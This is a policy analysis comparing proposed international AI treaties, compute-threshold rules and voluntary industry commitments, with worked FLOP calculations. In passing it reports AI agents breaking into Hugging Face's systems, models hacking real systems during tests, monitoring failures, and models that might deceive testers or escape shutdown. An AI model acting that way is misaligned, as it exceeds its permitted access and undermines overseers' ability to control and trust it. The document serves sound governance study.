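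The six months are the time Chinese developers would need to reach the level at which the Americans had stopped, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far that level is from superintelligence. Catching up is also easier than leading, because followers can distil stronger models. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese developers would have nothing better to copy and might slow down as they approached the frontier. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's lead. If he is right, China would need much more than six months to catch up during an American pause.

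How much this matters depends on what the pause is for. Six months might be enough to fix the kind of monitoring failures OpenAI found after July. A pause that short would be of little use to Scher and colleagues, who think a halt might have to last for decades.

A state might also restrain others without their agreement. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the Miotti-Wasil draft and founded the campaign group ControlAI, points out in Persuasion that Western countries and other democracies control the narrow supply chain for advanced AI chips. The United States and its allies could therefore refuse to sell chips to a country that raced ahead. Miotti still wants an international prohibition, partly because he expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips to make monitoring impossible, perhaps within a few years. Those advances would also make export controls much less effective.

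Countries without leading AI companies can use access to their markets as leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members should open their combined markets only to companies that test their models before release and accept independent audits. They would not need an agreement with the United States or China to do this. These conditions would be less effective for models that companies use only internally, like the one that drove the attack on Hugging Face.

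### Voluntary commitments under competition

The clearest case of a company weakening its own promise is Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have in place as its models become more capable. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped this pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

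Anthropic's policy change fits the argument closely, because a company that had presented itself as unusually cautious decided that it could not stop while others carried on. However, this is only one company, and it changed its policy openly instead of secretly breaking it. One could also argue that the original pledge was unrealistic and that the new one, which depends on what rivals do, is more likely to be kept when it is tested.

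The events of the following summer are partial evidence against the idea that competition always wins. After the July break-in, OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training, and in August it announced that it had paused part of that training for two weeks. Some of Anthropic's models had also hacked real systems during tests, and the company suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks, according to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after further incidents. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its new GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to Reuters. No treaty required any of this, and the delays must have been expensive.

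But these were mostly short pauses by companies that had just discovered failures in their own systems, and each company judged for itself when it was safe to continue. The companies also had concerns besides competition. By late August, according to Axios, Alabama's attorney general's office had subpoenaed OpenAI and other states had asked it to preserve documents. The pauses show that companies will stop for weeks to deal with a problem they can see, but not that a company would stop for years over a danger that hasn't appeared yet while its rivals kept going.

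Companies can also copy each other's good behaviour. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises three steps that Amodei proposed in September. Companies would give independent evaluators continuing access to check their safety practices, firms in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to unchecked development, and democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. There was less agreement on slowing down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

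On 29 September, the White House turned some of these ideas into a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it together with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of control:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
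- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor and doesn't specify a single testing method, so two companies could comply while holding themselves to very different standards. The accord's four layers also don't limit how fast a company may advance or require it to stop if an auditor finds a problem. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

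People close to the accord disagree about what comes next. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, as Basu reports. The text allows for later laws or regulations. It is too early to say whether the companies will keep their promises, so the accord is not yet evidence that voluntary commitments fail. But it indicates how little six competing companies were willing to promise when the public was alarmed and some of their own leaders were asking for a slowdown.

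### Mutual, binding and checkable limits

If all of this is right, it follows fairly directly that limits should apply to every major developer and that states need some way to check compliance. The case for making the limits legally binding is less direct. In the middle case of the worked example, where L is 220, inspections could be enough, and a non-binding arrangement might provide them. Binding law matters more when a state is tempted to cheat, because it gives the other parties grounds for a formal claim. But they would have to impose the penalty themselves, and treaties on other dangerous technologies have a mixed record.

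A binding limit would also have drawbacks, and some people who accept the danger still think them too great. The most obvious is the loss of AI's benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. The worked example leaves out such benefits, which can reverse its result. Suppose that racing brings each state medical and economic benefits worth 10, which it would lose by holding back. At L = 100, two racing states would each get 0, which is better than the −1 from mutual restraint. At L = 300, racing would still be worse, leaving each state with −20 rather than −3.

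Supporters of limits reply that people can have most of AI's benefits without the most dangerous systems. Aguirre proposes "Tool AI", which could be very capable but would not combine great autonomy, breadth and intelligence in one system. The MIRI draft would let people keep using current models and would exempt specialised applications such as self-driving cars. Nobody knows whether such tools could cure diseases as quickly as the systems Amodei has in mind. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo some benefits.

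Other critics worry about who would gain from a slowdown. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A limit on new models could protect the companies and countries that already have the best ones. A state whose developers were two years behind when the treaty took effect might have to stay behind.

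Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry police itself, though, and public rules would address that better than another industry pledge. Scher and colleagues argue that a race would concentrate power even more, because a successful superintelligence project might leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. They also admit that governments could abuse a treaty's enforcement measures, which would include tracking researchers as well as chips. Their proposed safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and shared control between states, would need to work in countries that have few such safeguards now.

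Some people accept the need for binding rules but would begin with national law. They have a strong case. Many leading developers are American, so one legislature could regulate them without waiting for a treaty. The United States would have to pass such a law to carry out a treaty anyway, and other governments have little reason to trust its promises about companies it doesn't regulate at home. Common Dreams describes several proposals from 2026. The Frontier Act would require the largest developers to be transparent, accept independent evaluation and report serious incidents promptly. A bill from Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would allow the government to block the release of unsafe models. The most drastic proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence.

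The stricter a national law is, the easier it is for opponents to argue that it will also benefit foreign rivals, so legislators may pass weak rules and keep the strong ones for an agreement that covers everyone. National legislation can also be slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September, Common Dreams expected Congress to consider none of these bills before January 2027.

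A treaty would hardly be faster, which is a reason to start early. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which is much more intrusive.

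The two routes are compatible, at least at first. Aguirre would begin immediately with closer oversight and stricter liability for developers, and work towards international agreements in the longer term. He proposes that companies measure and report their compute use in a standard way. A national law requiring this would not limit how much compute they use, but inspectors under a later treaty would need such records to do their job.

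## What the proposed treaties would forbid and allow

Supporters of a binding treaty disagree about what it should forbid. Some would cap the size of models, while others would require audits or ban particular uses and behaviours. The strictest proposals would prohibit superintelligence. The proposals also differ in whom they exempt and in the conditions for ending the restrictions.

### A cap with one exempt laboratory

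TAISC, the 2023 blueprint by Tolga Bilge and others, would allow only an international Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, according to a summary by Scholefield and colleagues. Nobody, including the laboratory, could train a model with more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 10,000 chips in the earlier calculation of training compute would reach this upper limit after 72 days.

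The exemption would let research on powerful models continue without a race between companies. The laboratory's staff would also work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. However, a model could be just as dangerous if the laboratory trained it. The upper limit would partly address this risk because it also applies to the laboratory, but only if the drafters set it at the right level.

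Scholefield and colleagues describe the upper ban as unconditional, so better safety research would not by itself lift it. If the parties also followed the 2023 treaty letter, they would lower the FLOP limits as algorithms improved.

### A moratorium on large models and human-level AI

Under the draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, states would forbid the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any AI system, civilian or military, above a compute threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil worked on the treaty together, although the current version of the paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), names only Miotti.

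The ban covers "possession and use", so it goes much further than a freeze. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. A university that had downloaded its weights would have to delete them, because the ban has no exception for existing models.

Smaller models would stay legal, but developers and users of models above a lower threshold would have to show that they were following safeguards such as independent audits and forecasts of dangerous capabilities. States could add their own stricter rules.

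The draft's second ban covers human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute a developer uses. The draft defines human-level AI as AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks without being confined to a narrow field. This definition is very loose, and the draft has no test for whether a system meets it. Someone could argue that a chatbot that writes software, translates novels and passes law exams already qualifies, and its developer could point to simple jobs it gets wrong. States that disagreed about what the treaty meant would have to settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means.

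The treaty text exempts no laboratory, though in a separate paper Miotti and Wasil propose a multinational consortium that could develop models above the same threshold. The treaty text also provides for an international agency, which states would promise to negotiate about later. The agency would research how to control very powerful AI, and could lift the compute moratorium if it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

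Miotti doesn't explain how the agency would get this evidence without building such systems first. The clause also covers only the compute threshold, so lifting that threshold would leave the separate ban on human-level AI in force until the parties amended the treaty. This is probably an oversight, since the preamble allows for creating human-level AI once the international community is confident of controlling it.

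### Permission that depends on audits

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would let companies, governments and armed forces train models above a compute threshold, with no model banned in advance, but they would have to let auditors examine each one during development. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would hold most of the power. Their experts would set the threshold, approve the timing of tests during development and examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management.

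Nobody would be exempt, and Scholefield and colleagues explicitly reject an exception for an international laboratory. A pause would apply to one model and presumably last until the institute was satisfied that the developer had dealt with the risk.

The Existential Risk Observatory, the non-profit where two of the three researchers work, had earlier proposed a more collective version, in which every party would halt any potentially unsafe training within its borders once AI came too close to loss of control. Governments would have had to agree on how close was too close. The 2025 proposal avoids this single decision, but auditors would have to make a similar one for every large model.

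The institutes are supposed to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, which would be difficult because current tests can't establish this. The British institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter the results, and nobody can foresee every way a model might cause harm.

Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, adds that a good score on a test for dangerous abilities doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. A model that can't answer questions about biology is probably no help to someone making a bioweapon, but a model that can answer them may not be much help either. He wants tests strong enough to persuade a sceptical politician, such as a randomised trial of whether access to the model helps non-experts. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to supply positive evidence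 of safety, although they accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

How strict a conditional treaty would be depends on what auditors do when evidence is missing. The treaty could come close to a moratorium if they counted doubt against the developer, but most models would pass if they counted it in the developer's favour. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that institutes could ask for a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks stay below a set level. The American nuclear regulator sets such a level for reactor cores, which should suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate the risk of core damage from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but there is no comparable method for an AI model that might deceive its testers.

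The institutes might also get deep access only to models developed in their own country, in which case they would have to accept each other's findings. For example, American officials would have to trust a Chinese auditor's verdict on a Chinese company, and vice versa. In early 2025 China had no official institute, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

### Red lines on uses and behaviours

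Red lines would apply to a model of any size. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, asks governments to agree on them by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Bengio, Yi Zeng and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese AI developer Z.ai (Zhipu) signed as an organisation, while the press release for the 2023 treaty letter listed no company.

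The organisers offer examples but don't endorse any particular red line, because they want scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions. Some examples concern what people do with AI:

- letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons
- using AI for mass surveillance or for scoring citizens' behaviour
- manipulating large populations with AI that persuades better than human experts

Other proposed bans concern what AI systems can do. For example, governments might ban deploying AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, or developing AI that nobody can shut down immediately after losing control of it.

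States will probably find it easier to agree on limits to how AI is used. The American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should stay in control of nuclear weapons, and all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a non-binding recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Rules about a model's behaviour raise the same problem as audits, because someone has to find out whether the model could help make a weapon. The rule about shutting systems down could also reach much further than its supporters expect. Nobody can recall published weights, so a strict reading might ban any open-weight model capable of acting beyond human control.

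Anything that does not cross the red lines would remain legal, including very large models. The organisers define red lines as prohibitions that hold under any circumstances, so they propose no conditions for lifting them. But several of their examples contain exceptions. The one on cyberattacks would forbid only the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, which seems to leave an army free to keep such an agent for itself.

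The call sets a deadline of the end of 2026 for an agreement that is operational and has robust enforcement. But in the organisers' own list of possible steps, the year would end with a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by ministers launching them. Even if governments followed that plan exactly, no new red line would be legally binding by then.

In early October 2026, with less than three months left, a binding agreement by the deadline looks very unlikely. The organisers' account of their progress up to the summer describes six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty, but no agreement between states on red lines. They report that participants in every workshop independently raised the same six dangers, including loss of control and attacks on computer systems. This list is useful preparation for negotiators, but they would still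 have to define each danger.

### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". By late July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports polling by the organisers in which 64% agreed with the call and only 5% supported the status quo. These results deserve some caution because a campaigning organisation did the polling, but the gap is large.

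Any AI short of superintelligence would stay legal. The statement does not say who would judge whether its conditions had been met, or whether a majority in the United States would count as public buy-in without agreement from people in China and India. Scientific consensus seems far off, because researchers in the AI Impacts surveys disagree widely about the danger.

The MIRI draft turns the demand into rules that inspectors could apply. States would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for runs in a range below that, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence with less compute. The university in the earlier example could keep DeepSeek-R1, but no one could train a new model with as much compute.

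*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from the same school of thought, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft is very strict, but its Article IV would let a council of states make exceptions by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. These exceptions could include training runs above the cap.

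Article II of the treaty defines superintelligence as a system that performs so far above the human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the article adds a presumption that anyone who breaks the treaty's training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove what a secret project was for, but a company that trained a weather model above the limits without permission would face the same presumption as one that was trying to build superintelligence.

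Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- There are strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project exists to develop AI cautiously.

World leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment or the concentration of power before ending the halt. Each extra condition would lengthen the halt and give any state that benefited from it another excuse to refuse to end it. Because nobody knows how hard alignment is, Scher and colleagues would rather plan for a halt of decades and let leaders shorten it later. They concede that leaders who suspected a rival of secretly building superintelligence might abandon the agreement and build it themselves.

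### General duties before limits

José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour a framework convention because they fear that a separate treaty for every AI problem would produce a patchwork of rules. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Villalobos and Maas also like that a convention can set precise duties where there is enough scientific certainty and political will, and looser ones elsewhere. They recognise that the looser duties might never become more precise. To prevent this, they would list the intended protocols at the outset, with dates for negotiating them, and offer members economic benefits such as access to markets.

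Duncan Cass-Beggs and others propose a more ambitious version in the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They list nine possible protocols, and their aims include reducing AI's risks, sharing its benefits and making legitimate global decisions about it. Like Bilge, they would reserve some development for an international laboratory and forbid some, but they define the boundaries by risk instead of compute. Only the laboratory could develop a model whose risk was more than "tolerable", and development that posed an "unacceptable" risk would be forbidden until adequate safety and control mechanisms were available.

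Rules based on risk come closer to what people fear, but they are harder to apply, because inspectors can agree on a FLOP count much more easily than on how much risk is tolerable. If a convention leaves limits to later protocols, those limits could come too late to prevent harm, but a state that would reject a cap today might sign such a convention and become more willing to accept limits later.

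### Pacing or prohibition

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) and Amodei's essay of September 2026 ask for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's three-step plan sets no maximum model size, and much of it could start without a treaty. Companies would still work towards more powerful systems, but more slowly and with more outside checks. The slowdown could end or tighten as people learned more.

The best argument for pacing is that prohibition might prevent people from ever meeting the conditions for lifting it. Researchers may need stronger models to discover how such models go wrong. They may also need AI's help with the research. One of Anthropic's teams is working on automating alignment research, as a team at OpenAI did before the company disbanded it. If automation works, a few years of careful progress could achieve more than a much longer halt. Pacing would also preserve more of the medical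 and economic benefits that Amodei expects.

Scher and colleagues doubt that automating alignment research would solve the problem. The first human-level systems may not be good enough to solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous if they had the wrong goals. People would also need good reason to believe that the systems were trying to help, or that they could get useful work out of them even if they weren't. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might succeed if companies were far more cautious than they are today, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble. They also accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, so their position is a little closer to that of the advocates of pacing than their preferred timetable suggests.

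The case for slowing development rather than stopping it depends largely on whether a dangerous model would show clear warning signs. If dangerous abilities develop gradually and evaluators recognise them, companies can slow down in time, and there is less reason to give up the benefits of further progress. But if a model's abilities jump between tests, a slower pace only postpones the accident. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports both sides to some extent. OpenAI could still stop its agents, but it had let an earlier alert pass, so pacing requires people who act on warnings as well as tests that produce them.

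The two camps could still take the same first steps. Scher and colleagues describe a staged route to their agreement that starts with transparency and confidence-building, and Amodei's evaluators would fit easily into it. If a company wanted to train a larger model and the evaluators had found nothing alarming, pacing would probably allow it but the MIRI draft would not.

### A hard case: the small model that does AI research

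A company could train a model with 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than any threshold in these drafts, and find that it can do much of the work of an AI research team. No model that small is known to be so capable, but the possibility is not far-fetched. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 1,000 times a fixed threshold today would need less than the threshold in a little over six years. Such a model could speed this up, since thousands of copies might look for more efficient algorithms at once.

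| Proposal | Would it catch the model? |
|---|---|
| TAISC | No, unless the parties had already lowered its limits far enough |
| Miotti-Wasil draft | Possibly, as human-level or highly dangerous AI |
| Conditional treaty | Only if the safety institutes had added criteria besides compute |
| Red lines | Only if governments adopted a suitable line on self-improvement |
| October 2025 statement | No, though it would forbid using the model to build superintelligence |
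| MIRI draft | Not through its training limits, but it would restrict much of the research |
| Cass-Beggs framework convention | Possibly, once a protocol on risk was in force |
| Amodei's slowdown | Evaluators might notice it if the company took part |

The Miotti-Wasil draft has the widest scope. The company could argue that AI research is one narrow field, so the model is not human-level AI. A government could reply that such research involves mathematics, programming, planning and writing, or could use the draft's broader ban on "highly dangerous" systems. Although the treaty would forbid the model, its compute-based safeguards would not apply to one so small. The company might therefore have no duty to let anyone test it, and the treaty would provide no reliable way to find it.

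One of the red-line examples, which seems to cover automated AI research, would prohibit AI systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". But a company that wanted faster research would simply authorise it. The company could also say that the model was designing a successor, not improving itself. To stop automated AI research, negotiators would have to forbid it even when a human had approved it, which the leading companies would find much harder to accept.

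The MIRI draft addresses the problem by restricting research. Article VIII of the related treaty text restricts work that makes frontier models more capable or more efficient, so the company could not lawfully use its model for that work. It may well have broken the same rule by creating such an efficient model. Enforcement would be difficult because inspectors would begin by checking whether chips were training new models or running existing ones, and an automated researcher could look like an existing model in ordinary use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if AI could automate much of AI development, controls would be needed on running models as well as on training them. Their agreement is meant to stop progress before anyone builds such a system, and it would be much less secure if it came too late.

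Drafters could close part of the gap by adding a capability test to the compute threshold. The campaign group PauseAI proposes something similar, with rules that also cover models that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4. But PauseAI acknowledges that capabilities are hard to predict and that the rule may be hard to enforce. To find an unusually capable small model, inspectors would have to test many ordinary ones, including models that students could train on a modest budget.

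## Limits on training compute and on research

A developer can apply a compute threshold before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The developer estimates how much compute training will need and compares the figure with the treaty's limits. Depending on the result, it can start training, must ask for permission or must drop the plan.

### Estimating a training run in advance

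For a language model, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters, meaning the weights and the few other numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model trains on. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

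Suppose a company wants to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A treaty would have to define these quantities carefully. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues report for this model. Using all 671 billion would overstate the training compute by a factor of 18.

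A treaty also needs to define the unit of compute. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. The MIRI draft converts all operations to a 16-bit standard, or uses the raw count if that is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching to shorter numbers. The Miotti-Wasil draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Since developers now do most of their training with 16 bits or fewer, a company could argue that it had used hardly any FLOP. Negotiators could fix this definition in one sentence.

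### From a plan to permission or refusal

The MIRI draft has the most detailed procedure. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the company in the example would have to give up its 70-billion-parameter model. If it tried a model with 8 billion parameters and the same data, the estimate would be 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. This is below the ban but above 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and the following steps would apply:

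1. The company's government reports the run to the treaty's technical body before training starts. The report includes the code, the training data and the compute estimate.
2. Inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.
3. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes.
4. During training, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, and monitor how it develops.
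5. If the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour, the technical body can order a pause until it considers the run safe.

Companies would dislike several of these steps. Training data are among their most valuable secrets, although inspectors could not take copies. The double approval would also let an official from a rival country block a company's product, and the article doesn't list the permissible reasons.

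A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens would need only 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and its developer could train it without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues chose the lower threshold partly to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen Nvidia H100 AI chips cost around $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

### Where the thresholds lie

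Other proposals use different numbers. PauseAI (2024) would allow training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if someone could guarantee their safety, and it counts any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as more powerful. Robert Trager and others, who propose that an international body certify how well each state regulates AI, suggest 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues.

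The table lists these thresholds in order, with some laws and models for comparison. Each model is in the row of the highest threshold it exceeds.

| Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | Models above it (estimated FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti-Wasil draft: regulation | – |
| 10²² | MIRI draft: approval and monitoring | – |
| 10²³ | TAISC: joint laboratory only | GPT-3 (3 × 10²³) |
| 10²⁴ | Miotti-Wasil and MIRI drafts: ban; Trager and others: regulation | DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴), DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴), gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10²⁴) |
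| 10²⁵ | PauseAI: no training without a guarantee of safety; EU AI Act: duties for models with systemic risk | GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵) |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | TAISC: ban for everyone | Llama 3.1 405B (4 × 10²⁵) |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order of 2023: reporting | Largest runs of 2025 (5 × 10²⁶) |

OpenAI and Meta published enough about GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 for anyone to calculate their training compute with the formula. The figures for GPT-4 and for the largest runs are outsiders' estimates and could be wrong by a wide margin.

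The national rules have higher thresholds because they require less of developers. President Biden's order, which his successor revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A Californian bill with the same threshold would have imposed safety duties, but the governor vetoed it. A reporting threshold set slightly too low does little harm because a developer can file a report and carry on, but a ban with too low a threshold would deprive people of useful models.

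The lowest threshold in the table is 10²¹ FLOP, where the duty to show safeguards begins in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The duty applies to users as well as developers. The model with 8 billion parameters was trained with 720 times the threshold amount of compute. A dental practice that used it to write appointment letters might have to produce a risk assessment, unless national regulators decided that much lighter safeguards were suitable for dentists.

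### Models that already exceed a cap

Many models have already been trained with more compute than a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025, and there must be more now.

The Miotti-Wasil draft would make people give these models up, since it also bans possession and use. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent, as it limited the size of warships and made the major naval powers scrap dozens of them. Disposal is harder to verify for a published model, because nobody can confirm that every copy is gone, while foreign observers can watch a navy sink a battleship.

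The MIRI draft would let people keep using old models of any size, but would limit further training to 10²³ FLOP per model. That is 2.5% of the compute originally used to train DeepSeek-R1. A developer could correct faults and perhaps teach the model some new skills, but not rebuild it.

This limit applies to each post-training run, so a developer might try to split a long run into many short ones. A hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would total 9 × 10²³ FLOP, but none would be large enough to need approval. Drafters could prevent this by applying the limit to the total training a model receives after the treaty takes effect.

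Companies that already had large models would also keep their lead. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the deadline could sell access to it for years, while a newcomer could train a model with at most one five-hundredth of that compute. Governments that expected a treaty would therefore have a reason to push their companies to train large models before it took effect.

### Why the thresholds have to fall

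A fixed cap permits better models every year, because researchers keep improving the design of networks, the training methods and the selection of data.

Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, which would reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 27 in three years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one that previously took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To keep the permitted capability constant, governments would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

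If efficiency rose sixfold each year, it would be 216 times higher after three years. A training run under the same cap could then achieve what once took 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the cap would have to fall to 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to hold capability constant. That is less than half the level at which the MIRI draft would begin monitoring.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, but their data were consistent with anything from five to fourteen months, or yearly gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times. They measured how well models predict text, so the result leaves out most of what developers have since gained from post-training. In early 2025, Amodei guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year.

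| Yearly gain in efficiency | Original compute matched by a 10²⁴ run after three years | Cap that holds capability constant after three years | Years until that cap falls to 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 7.8 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 |

After three years, the right cap is 37 times as high at the slowest rate as at the fastest. A treaty body that assumed the wrong rate could forbid many harmless models or permit some that the parties meant to stop.

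DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and did better on common tests with about a seventh of the compute. This roughly matches a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, which would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 6.8 over that period. A comparison of two models is weak evidence, though, and the true gain was probably larger because V3 was clearly the better model.

Lowering the cap would also require the treaty body to reduce the number of chips allowed outside monitored data centres. The MIRI draft would let owners keep up to 16 H100s, or other chips with the same capacity, unmonitored because a group that small would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The same 16 chips could reach a cap of 3.7 × 10²² FLOP in 27 days. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continued for long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those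 and think it would be wrong to try.

A fixed cap would still cause some delay. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 500 times as much compute as the cap of 10²⁴ would allow. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, new models trained under the cap would take 5.7 years to catch up with them. If it grew sixfold every year, they would take about 3.5 years. A cap might slow these gains, since researchers test ideas by training models. It might also speed them up, because companies that could no longer build bigger models would put their money into better algorithms.

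### What a threshold can miss

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, published a well-known critique of compute thresholds in 2024. She objects that governments overestimate how well anyone can predict what a model of a given size will do, because scaling laws are only observed patterns. The laws describe how a model's average error falls as compute grows, but they don't predict at what point a model becomes able to help someone make a nerve agent, which is what a government needs to know.

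Supporters of thresholds accept part of this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) allows for "occasional surprising leaps" in the link between compute and performance. It defends thresholds as a first filter for duties such as reporting and evaluation, for which a rough measure may be good enough. If such a filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on tests, whereas a cap would bar anyone from building the model. Hooker's critique is therefore much more damaging to the Miotti-Wasil and MIRI bans than to a reporting rule like Biden's.

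Reinforcement learning raises a different difficulty. In this form of post-training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or a person marks the attempts, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to the good ones. It can greatly improve a model's mathematics or programming with a fraction of the original compute. The MIRI draft counts this training, but its limit of 10²³ FLOP still allows a lot of it. With a model like DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, writing a token and then learning from it takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations, so the limit would allow roughly 34 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. Nobody can be sure how much that would improve an existing model.

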